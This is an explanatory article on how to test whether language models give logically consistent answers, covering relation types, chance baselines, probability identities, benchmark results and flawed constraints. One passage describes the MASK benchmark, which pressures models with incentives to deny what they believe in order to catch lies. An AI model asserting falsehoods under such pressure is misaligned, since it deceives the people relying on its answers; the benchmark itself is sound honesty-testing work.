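# Measuring belief consistency in language models

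## What a consistency test measures

A consistency test checks whether a language model's answers to several related questions can all be true together. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered Yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but No to "Does a sparrow have feet?"

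A consistency test can reveal an error without an answer key. Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the rule "if a sparrow is a bird, and birds have feet, then a sparrow has feet" excludes only Yes, Yes, No. Macaw gave that combination, so at least one of its answers must be false. The test doesn't show which one, because changing any single answer would remove the conflict. A reader who blames the answer about the sparrow's feet is relying on prior knowledge of sparrows, which the test doesn't use. A model can also pass with false answers, for example by answering No to all three questions.

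A *relation* is the kind of link that holds between questions, such as implication (the link in this example), paraphrase, negation or mutual exclusion. A *constraint* is one instance of a relation with specific content, such as the rule about sparrows, birds and feet, and it determines which combinations of answers are allowed. A *violation* is a combination that the constraint forbids. An if-then constraint is *applicable* only when the model answers that the "if" part is true. If Macaw had answered that a sparrow is not a bird, its answer about the sparrow's feet could not have violated the constraint.

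*Consistency* is the degree to which a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, whereas *accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. Macaw answered two of the three sparrow questions correctly but still violated the only constraint. When the answers are probabilities, the corresponding property is *coherence*, which means agreement with the laws of probability. A model that gives 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird and has feet" and 0.6 to "a sparrow has feet" is incoherent, because a sparrow cannot be more likely to have both properties than to have one of them.

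Mitchell and colleagues also found inconsistencies like the sparrow example when they tested two sizes of Macaw on 12,636 yes/no facts about 85 entities. The smaller model violated 16.5% of the applicable constraints and the larger one 12.9%. These rates are from before they applied ConCoRD, their method for revising a batch of answers so that fewer conflict.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token from this distribution (*sampling*), appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.7 and No a probability of 0.3 after the prompt "Does a sparrow have feet?" Ten runs will produce about seven Yeses and three Noes, so a tester who runs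 the prompt only once has a 30% chance of recording the less likely answer.

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The model computes a raw score *s* for each token, and the probability of token *i* at temperature *T* is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. With only two candidates, this amounts to raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 7 to 3 stay as they are at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become 49 to 9, so that Yes comes up 84% of the time, and at *T* = 2 it comes up about 60% of the time. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the most probable token.

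In theory, temperature 0 gives the same text every time, but in practice it often does not, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The texts varied because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then shifts the results very slightly, which is enough to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Without it, the texts first diverged after 102 identical tokens, where 992 runs had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Queens is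 part of New York City, so these statements agree even though the wording differs.

Testers often cannot set the temperature of the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Reasoning is also permanently on in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Such a model generates its reasoning token by token, and the final Yes or No depends on that reasoning. The tester cannot read the 0.7 off directly and has to estimate it by running the prompt many times and counting the answers.

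The result also depends on what the model can see when it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that every request (a *call*) has to include the whole conversation so far, although an optional beta feature can now store the conversation between calls. If a tester sends the three sparrow questions in three separate calls, the call about the sparrow's feet doesn't include the earlier answer that a sparrow is a bird. The calls share only the wording of the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so any consistency between the answers comes from those. Within a single conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account, and the test is closer to checking whether it keeps track of what it has already said.

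The *readout* consists of the wording, the settings, the choice between separate calls and one conversation, and the rule that turns the output into a Yes, a No or a probability. For Macaw, it was a multiple-choice question with Yes and No as the options. The same model may give different answers under a different readout.

### Belief as a working term

Mitchell and colleagues write that conflicting answers make it hard to determine a model's "true" belief. In consistency testing, a *belief* is whatever a model treats as true in its answers, under a stated readout. By this definition, Macaw believed that a sparrow is a bird, whether or not it believed this the way a person does.

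Researchers have argued about the stronger claim for some time. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that even a thermostat has beliefs, if a belief is just an informational state with no motive attached. They concluded that models at the time had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. In the published version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) narrowed the wording to "only limited consistency between factual beliefs", a claim that a test can settle.

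Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the model takes something to be true, and assume that each answer reflects this number with some noise. They gave each model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments). Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. It is useful to describe the model as having a belief about a case if one number is enough to explain its answers, but not if the answers are inconsistent. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less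 capable models did much worse. The 2021 verdict therefore applies to the models of that time, though Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to use the word "belief".

Their study also suggests that, for a model that reasons, the model's belief averaged over many runs may differ from the belief a single run reaches after reasoning, and a tester can report either. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several independent stretches of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the stretches of reasoning.

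### Why people measure consistency

The most obvious reason to use a consistency test is that it needs no ground truth. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares it to cross-examination, where a court judges a witness's credibility by whether the account holds up under repeated questioning. The paper's measure samples a model's answers to a question, samples them again with a neutral sentence placed before the question, and computes how much the distribution of answers changes. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, one such sentence is "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." This sentence has no bearing on the answer, so if the model has a settled answer, the distribution should stay the same. The measure never uses the correct answer, although Wu and colleagues found that answers that changed less were more often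 correct. This makes consistency tests attractive where an answer key is expensive or does not exist yet, as with forecasts.

Consistency also affects whether one answer can represent what a model believes. Most benchmarks assume it can, since they ask each question only once. This assumption is fairly good for the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, where the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models, it had considerably less.

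Asking the same question again, however, is a weak safeguard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters and grades how well each belief survives changes in the surrounding information. Among beliefs that had the same probability when measured individually, those with the lower stability grade shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. The individual probabilities alone could not have revealed this difference. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) selects only questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 runs, which standard metrics would count as known, and then uses neighbouring questions to find out which of those consistently correct answers are fragile.

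Tests of honesty depend on consistency more directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it. Identifying a lie therefore requires knowing what the model believes. The MASK procedure asks the model neutrally, three times, about a proposition such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". For yes/no propositions, it adds two indirect questions. A separate prompt gives the model an incentive to deny the proposition. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having "no belief", and nothing it asserts under pressure can count as a lie.

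The MASK honesty score is one minus the share of lies among *all* examples, including those where the model has no consistent belief. A model with inconsistent answers can therefore score as more honest than a model with consistent ones, without being any more truthful under pressure. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so differences in this score between small and large models partly reflect differences in consistency. Some of their analyses leave out the examples without a consistent belief, which seems better for comparing models of different sizes.

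### Terms and choices

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found neither an agreed definition of consistency nor a standard way to assess it. Some researchers tailor a definition to their own task, others give none, and some of the definitions contradict each other. For example, Mitchell and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean that answers to different questions are logically compatible. Wu and colleagues use it to mean agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, and in one study that Novikova and colleagues discuss, it means the stability of a model's explanations across similar inputs. A model that denied a hundred times in a row that the sparrow has feet would be perfectly self-consistent in Wu's sense, but would contradict itself every time in Mitchell's. The metrics also vary. Older studies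 mostly measured how closely the words of two answers matched, while later ones compare their meaning, usually by averaging over pairs of answers.

It is hard to interpret a consistency score without knowing the choices behind it. The tester first picks the relations to test, then writes the constraints and checks that they are true. The tester then chooses a readout and how many times to repeat each prompt. The tester must also decide how to compare answers, which is easy for Yes and No but difficult for free text, and how to treat abstentions (refusals, "I don't know" and "cannot be determined"). Finally, the tester chooses a score and a baseline to compare it with, such as the model's accuracy on the same questions or the consistency of human respondents.

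## Choosing which relations to test

The relations chosen determine which conflicts a test can find. The table lists the main relations for yes/no questions. Its last three columns show how a respondent with no knowledge would do by tossing a coin for every answer, always answering Yes, or always answering No.

| Relation | Example | Forbidden answers | Coin toss passes | Always Yes | Always No |
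|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Is a sparrow a bird? Does a sparrow count as a bird? | Yes–No, No–Yes | 50% | passes | passes |
| Contraposition | Is every sparrow a bird? Is everything that is not a bird also not a sparrow? | Yes–No, No–Yes | 50% | passes | passes |
| Implication | Is a sparrow a bird? Is a sparrow an animal? | Yes–No | 75% | passes | passes |
| Transitivity | Is a sparrow a bird? Is every bird an animal? Is a sparrow an animal? | Yes–Yes–No | 87.5% | passes | passes |
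| Mutual exclusion | Is a sparrow a bird? Is a sparrow a fish? | Yes–Yes | 75% | fails | passes |
| Negation | Is it true that a sparrow is a bird? Is it false that a sparrow is a bird? | Yes–Yes, No–No | 50% | fails | fails |
| Two exhaustive alternatives | Is 7 odd? Is 7 even? | Yes–Yes, No–No | 50% | fails | fails |

### Paraphrase

Two paraphrases of a question should get the same answer. If a model answers them differently, its answer depends on the wording. A model can pass this test by giving the same false answer to every paraphrase.

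*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test for BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. The only logical relation it tests is paraphrase. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 factual relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. Two patterns for that relation are "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". The tester replaces X with a series such as *Homeland*, leaves Y blank, and checks whether the model chooses the same network both times.

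The researchers collected the patterns in four steps. They took one pattern per factual relation from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions. They added paraphrases from LPAQA, an automatically generated collection, leaving out the incorrect ones. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both halves of a known fact and extracted more patterns by hand. Finally, they wrote some themselves. Two other experts reviewed the patterns and dropped any they could not agree on.

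Only 31 of the 38 factual relations count towards the consistency score, because the other seven allow several correct answers. For example, if a model outputs Albania as a neighbour of Greece for one pattern and Bulgaria for another, both answers are correct. For the other 31, the test compares every pair of patterns for every subject, giving n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n patterns. Relations have 2 to 20 patterns, so each subject has 1 to 190 pairs. Elazar and colleagues average the score over relations so that those with many patterns don't dominate it.

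To check the patterns, the researchers showed graduate students 156 pairs intended as paraphrases and 61 control pairs that were not. The students agreed with the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures may be slightly high, because only one student judged each pair and the researchers asked for a second look whenever the judgment differed from their own. The students also compared each new pattern only with the original LAMA pattern, whereas the test compares all the patterns with each other.

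Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the factual relation. It is 100% consistent by construction. Adding more paraphrases would never reveal that it ignores the subject, because each paraphrase requires the same answer.

### Relations that require different answers

Asking about a statement and its negation exposes a model that gives the same reply to everything. Exactly one of the two must be true, so answering Yes to both or No to both is inconsistent. A model that has the facts exactly backwards still passes, because its two answers differ.

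Some models give the same answer to almost every question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether a conclusion follows from premises with words like "probably" and "might". They used valid and invalid inferences, each with affirmative and negated questions, so Yes was correct in two of the four groups and No in the other two. The small model Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, but it was right 99.7% and 87.8% of the time in the groups where the correct answer was Yes, and only 16.0% and 3.0% in the groups where it was No.

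Hasan and colleagues report a *competence floor*, which is the lower of a model's accuracy on Yes questions and its accuracy on No questions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers by coin toss scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. The researchers turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the models might score higher with full reasoning.

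When an open question is negated, models often repeat their original answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer, here "Madrid", in 37 to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. A paraphrase test would count this repetition as consistent. However, the questions are odd, and a model that took the "not" for a mistake would also answer "Madrid".

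The wording of a negation can cause an apparent violation. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement, so a Yes may mean that the statement is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 78.5% of Hasan and colleagues' negated questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it false that…?" avoids this ambiguity. A tester can also avoid negation by using two exhaustive alternatives, such as odd and even.

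Negation pairs catch a preference for a particular word, but they miss a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains. A model with this tendency answers No to "Do you agree?" and Yes to "Do you disagree?", which is consistent. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts fit a tendency to reject the statement better. When Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", it chose the first, which corresponds to agreement, in 2,915 of 3,394 cases. Consistent answers to "Do you disagree?" would therefore include 2,915 Noes, but the model gave only 1,390. Braun counts this as an increase by comparing it with the 479 cases in which the model chose the second option. All five models gave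 fewer Noes to this question than would be consistent with their neutral choices. Adding a neutral choice between two options to a negation pair is useful because it can reveal a tendency to reject the statement.

Mutual exclusion is a weaker constraint than negation because it rules out only answering Yes to both questions. A model that says a sparrow is both a bird and a fish has contradicted itself, but one that answers No to both has not, because an animal can be neither. This test therefore doesn't catch a model that answers No to every question.

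### If-then relations

A model violates an implication only when it answers Yes to the "if" part and No to the "then" part. In their tests of Macaw, Mitchell and colleagues counted only constraints whose "if" part the model accepted. This removes the passes that come from rejecting the "if" part, but a model that always says Yes still passes.

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A". The two are equivalent, so a model should accept both or neither. A model that accepts the rule but rejects its contrapositive either can apply the rule in only one direction or has mishandled the negations. The test does not detect a false rule if the model accepts both forms. The converse, "if B, then A", is not equivalent to the rule, so using it by mistake creates a faulty constraint.

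Transitivity links two premises to a conclusion. A violation shows that the model accepts each premise separately but doesn't combine them. The model can avoid a violation by rejecting either premise, so a model that answers by coin toss passes 87.5% of the time.

Transitivity also applies to preferences. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Three items allow eight sets of pairwise choices, and two of these form a cycle, so random choices pass 75% of the time. For four items this falls to 37.5%, and for five to about 12%. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) scores subsets of a fixed size so that scores are comparable across collections of different sizes. A perfect score means the model's choices fit some ranking, which may still be a bad one.

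### Probability identities

When the answers are probabilities, each relation becomes an equation or an inequality. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes these four:

- paraphrase: P(A) = P(A′), where A′ is another wording of A
- negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- implication, if A implies B: P(A) ≤ P(B)
- "and" and "or": P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

To be consistent, a forecaster that gives 0.5 to rain, 0.4 to strong wind and 0.2 to both must give 0.7 to at least one of the two occurring. Probabilities can reveal conflicts that yes/no answers don't show. If a model gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation, rounding produces a consistent Yes and No, but the probabilities sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

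A model that always answers 0.5 satisfies all four conditions. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) mentions this case for the negation identity. A test with three mutually exclusive and exhaustive alternatives will catch such a model, because the three probabilities must add up to 1 and three answers of 0.5 add up to 1.5. The only constant answer that passes this test is one third, which fails negation, so no constant passes both.

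The two tests can also produce different results on a real system. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" had a sum that differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. Jev's probability for each single-label statement was about 0.047 too high on average. This excess is counted once in a negation pair and three times in the three-way sum, which accounts for the extra 0.14.

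### Separating logical failures from surface failures

A model that fails on contrapositives may have trouble with contraposition, or it may change its answers whenever the wording changes. A *surface control*, which changes the wording but not the logic, helps separate these explanations. The tester compares the model's failure rate on the control with its failure rate on contrapositives.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, use the passive voice as a surface control in their benchmark, CRTBench. It has 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven types of reasoning, and each family has a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version restates the rule as "If the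 ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The passive version asks whether the ground "is made wet".

All 350 families include a double negation and a negation flip, which is the only reformulation that reverses the correct Yes or No answer. Contrapositives appear in 290 families and the passive voice in 300. Sixty families have a rewritten quantifier (such as "no bird lacks feathers" for "all birds have feathers"), and 50 use De Morgan's laws, by which "not both A and B" is the same as "not A or not B". Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly.

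| Model | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Quantifier | De Morgan | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 100 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 91.7 | 100 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
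| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 83.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 90.0 | 100 | 99.7 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 98.7% on passive-voice rewordings. Rewording alone hardly affected its score, so the 26.3-point gap must come from something specific to contrapositives. The gap for o4-mini was only 1.1 points (98.6% and 99.7%).

The control also corrects for ordinary mistakes, which lower both scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on contrapositives (92.8% and 93.8%), but the gap between contrapositive and passive-voice scores was 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.9 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4 got 4.9% of the base questions wrong, and a pair with a wrong base answer can never count as consistent. Wrong base answers probably explain most of its contrapositive failures. They explain very few of GPT-5.4-mini's,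 since it failed on about 80 contrapositive pairs but got only four base questions wrong.

A control is useful only to the extent that it matches the reformulation it is compared to. In the rain example, the contrapositive adds two negations and the passive version adds none, so the gap between them could reflect a model's trouble with negation in general. Some of the labels in CRTBench are also imprecise. For example, the "passive" version of the question whether cats are mammals asks whether the statement is accurate "based on established facts", which isn't a change of voice.

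Imel and Qi matched their control more closely. They used 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a red or a blue token, and asked three small models for the probability of each outcome. They then reworded each question without changing which outcome it was about. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by two to ten times as much as rewording changed the answers. Trouble with the word "not" cannot explain this failure, because neither outcome contains it.

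Without such a control, the cause of a violation is uncertain, and Li and colleagues note that they had none. They did ask about the same event as both "not X" and "Y or Z", and Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average. That difference is almost as large as Jev's negation violation of 0.064, so sensitivity to wording could account for part of the violation.

### When larger models look less consistent

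Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, call their approach declarative because the tester writes each constraint as an explicit logical formula, then computes the probability that the model satisfies it. They tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to answer questions.

One item starts with "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the scientific name of the cat flea. If the model accepts "flea" as the next word, it should also accept "insect". The raw probability of a word is a poor guide to acceptance, since many suitable words have to share a total of 1. Richardson and colleagues therefore raise it by an amount that depends on how many plausible continuations there are. This gives a probability p that the model accepts "flea" and a probability q that it accepts "insect". Treating the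 two as independent, they compute the probability that the implication holds as

1 − p(1 − q).

The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, had p = 0.07 and q = 0.78, which gives a 0.98 probability of satisfying the implication. The 12-billion-parameter model had p = 0.83 and q = 0.03, which gives 0.19. Answering by coin toss gives 0.75, so the small model passes and the large one fails. The next table shows the percentage of items on which the smallest and largest models of each family did better than a coin toss.

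| Relation | Gemma 3, 270M → 12B | Llama 3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 79.7 → 45.2 | 68.7 → 50.0 | 82.8 → 64.1 |
| Transitivity | 81.0 → 40.4 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 76.4 → 56.4 |
| Negation | 18.5 → 19.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 17.2 → 20.9 |
| Exclusive categories | 48.7 → 54.7 | 64.0 → 60.0 | 58.2 → 65.9 |
| Exclusive locations | 18.5 → 23.8 | 31.5 → 16.1 | 9.1 → 12.6 |

Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The small Gemma model passes the flea item mainly because it doesn't recognise the flea, so the "if" part hardly applies. The large model recognises it and assigns most of its probability to the specific word "flea", which leaves little for "insect". If someone asked it whether a flea is an insect, its output might still be yes.

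A variant that requires the model to accept all the true statements in an item supports this explanation for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In this variant, the smallest and largest models in each family scored almost the same on implication (39.5% and 40.7% for Gemma 3, 51.6% and 53.3% for Qwen3). For Llama 3, the score still fell from 60.8% for the smallest model to 43.9% for the largest, so unrecognised premises cannot be the whole reason for that drop.

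Pooling the five Gemma 3 scores would hide these differences between relations. Their average falls from 49.3% to 36.7%, which looks like a general loss of consistency. But the average for negation and the two kinds of exclusion alone rises from 28.6% to 32.6%, so which model appears more consistent depends on which relations are tested.

### Balancing a set and reporting the scores

A balanced set has equal numbers of constraints that require the same answer and constraints that require different answers, preferably about the same facts. If it has as many negation pairs as paraphrase pairs, a respondent that always gives the same answer passes half of them, no better than a coin toss. Implications and transitivity don't count towards this balance, because that respondent passes them all. For probabilities, the set needs both two-way and three-way alternatives. Before testing any model, it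 is worth scoring a coin toss, constant Yes, constant No and (for probabilities) constant 0.5 on the set. If one of these scores well, the set needs more constraints that this baseline fails.

Each relation should have its own score, along with the number of constraints and the score of a coin toss. For if-then relations, the report should also give the number of applicable constraints. A score of 80% means different things for different relations. Richardson and colleagues use the formula

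(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

to express how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves. By this measure, 80% is worth 0.6 on paraphrase but only 0.2 on implication.

The direction of the violations is also informative. When Li and colleagues read probabilities from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in only four. This imbalance suggests a reluctance to say Yes. For probabilities, the report should give both the average size of the violations and their signed average, because positive and negative violations cancel in the signed average. On a set of refuted claims, Imel and Qi found that each pair's probabilities summed to only 0.02 above 1 on average, although the typical pair's sum differed from 1 by 0.29.

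Violation sizes from different relations are not always on the same scale. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measures negation violations by the distance of one sum from 1, but paraphrase violations by the largest gap among several wordings, which can only grow as the tester adds wordings. Even when all scores are percentages, a pooled score depends on how many constraints each relation has. If all 1,400 CRTBench pairs counted equally, double negation would have seven times the weight of De Morgan's laws. High reasoning would then raise GPT-5.4-mini's pooled score from 88% to 94%, even though its score on quantifiers fell from 90% to 70%. A tester who has to give a single number should average the relations' scores, state the weights, and print the separate scores next to the average.

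## Checking that the constraints are true

A constraint must be true for a violation to show that a model's answers conflict. Suppose a tester writes 100 implications about animals, and five are false because they ignore exceptions, such as "if a penguin is a bird, then a penguin can fly". A model that knows every exception violates these five and scores 95%, because it gives answers such as that a penguin is a bird and can't fly. A model that answers by stereotype, and says that penguins fly, scores 100% and ranks above the more accurate model.

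False constraints matter more as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 applicable constraints are false, a model that gets all 50 exceptions right will produce 50 false alarms. If it also violates 20% of the 950 true constraints, it has 190 real violations, and false alarms make up 21% of the total. A model that gets the same exceptions right but violates only 2% of the true constraints has 19 real violations, and false alarms make up 72% of the total.

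### Generalisations with exceptions

"Birds fly" is a *generic*, a sentence that states a regularity but allows exceptions. *Know your exceptions* (2024), a study of how to represent exceptions formally, separates such generalisations from universal ones like "every bird is an animal". *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) describes a mistake that generics can lead to, which is concluding that penguins can fly because they are birds and birds can fly. The sparrow rule from the first section has the same form. It works because sparrows do have feet, but if we replace sparrows with penguins and having feet with flying, the "forbidden" answers Yes, Yes, No are all correct.

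A tester can check whether a model reads a sentence like "Birds fly" as a generic or as a claim about every bird. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) first asks whether the sentence is true. If the model answers yes, the next prompt states that penguins don't fly and repeats the question. A model that reads the sentence as a generic should still answer yes, while one that reads it as a claim about every bird should change its answer.

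The rules that Mitchell and colleagues used to test Macaw contain generalisations of this sort. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) made these rules from entries about 121 common concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, so that (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". After removing factually incorrect rules by hand, they had 1,836 implications. They added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as dog and bird, by assuming that siblings in a hierarchy of nouns exclude each other. They describe this as an approximation, and it fails for many nouns. For example, singers and actors are both kinds of performer, but one person can be both.

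The same rules also produced most of the truth labels. For each of 85 animals and plants, the researchers labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact in the network implied, and derived the rest from the rules. They called the labels "silver" because the rules are soft, meaning they don't necessarily hold for every entity. A model that answers correctly about an exception can therefore be penalized twice, once for violating the constraint and once for getting the fact "wrong". If accuracy and consistency rise together on these data, part of the reason may be that both scores depend on the same rules.

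Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless treated the rules as a gold standard and wrote them as universal formulas. When they used the rules to correct the larger Macaw model's answers, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed truths against accepted falsehoods) reached 0.905, compared with 0.931 when a second model estimated the constraints between statements. This shows that a hand-collected list isn't always the best set of constraints for correcting answers. It doesn't prove that the gold rules are false, because the labels behind both scores come from those rules.

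### Weighting soft constraints

BeliefBank gives each constraint a weight, the penalty for violating it, so a rule with exceptions could count for less than a strict one. But Kassner and colleagues used only two weights, one for all the implications and exclusions and one for reversed rules such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or…". "Birds fly" would thus have the same weight as "birds are animals". The weights also affected only the correction of answers, and the consistency score counted every applicable constraint equally.

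Weak constraints can add up to a wrong conclusion. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the program that corrected its answers changed this to "a rat is a cat". Several rules weakly suggested that rats are cats, because rats have tails and catch mice, and together they outweighed a strong rule against it.

Weights wouldn't fix the penguin example either. If each of the five false constraints counts half as much as a true one, the knowledgeable model scores 95/97.5, or 97.4%, and the stereotyping model still scores 100%. It is also unclear how to choose a good weight, since a generic doesn't specify how many individuals fit it. Even an accurate figure for the share of birds that fly would apply only to an unspecified bird, not to penguins, which don't fly.

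### Questions with several correct answers

A paraphrase constraint can be false as well. ParaRel's consistency score is meant to cover only relations with a single correct answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports entries that break this rule. For example, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console. A model that answers Sony to one wording and Nintendo to the other has not contradicted itself.

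The researchers removed every subject that appeared more than once within a relation. They dropped the whole official-language relation because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. Their corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 entries, down from 23,097.

Some of the remaining answers overlap. For example, the permitted answers for a person's place of birth include both Glasgow and Scotland. Both are correct for someone born in Glasgow, but if a model gives one answer to one wording of the question and the other to another, the test records a violation because the words differ. Hagström and colleagues found overlaps like this in 12 of the 30 relations. They also found three other features that could affect the score. The table gives the percentage of pairs of wordings that received the same answer, with and without each feature.

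| Feature | BERT-large, with | BERT-large, without | LLaMA 65B, with | LLaMA 65B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping answers | 51 | 67 | 67 | 74 |
| Awkward answer ("named after Sun") | 45 | 59 | 43 | 68 |
| One awkward template ("died at Edinburgh") | 48 | 72 | 62 | 77 |
| Answer resembles the subject ("Nokia N9", "Nokia") | 81 | 55 | 86 | 76 |

The first row compares 12 relations with 18 others, so some of the difference may come from the facts themselves. Atlas-large, a model that looks up passages before answering, scored about the same on both groups (78% and 77%). The other rows compare cases within the same relations, but cover only three relations for awkward answers, six for awkward templates and nine for resemblance.

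Awkward wording doesn't make a constraint false. "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" is clear enough, and Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should cope with such small flaws. But the resulting violations are evidence of sensitivity to language, so a tester shouldn't report them as unstable knowledge of where people died. Other constraints are true but too easy to satisfy, which raises the score. For example, a model can complete "Nokia N9 is produced by…" by copying the first word.

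### Near-equivalent wordings

*Quasi-paraphrases* are sentences that mean roughly the same thing. Whether a model should give them the same answer depends on the question. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) use a narrower idea, the *label-preserving paraphrase*, which must keep the correct answer to the task, contradict nothing in the context, and fit the same situation.

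In one problem, a man is standing in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the model has to decide whether a further sentence makes it more or less likely that he is smiling. "The man got a discount" and "The man saved 10% with a coupon" both make it more likely, so the model should give the same verdict each time.

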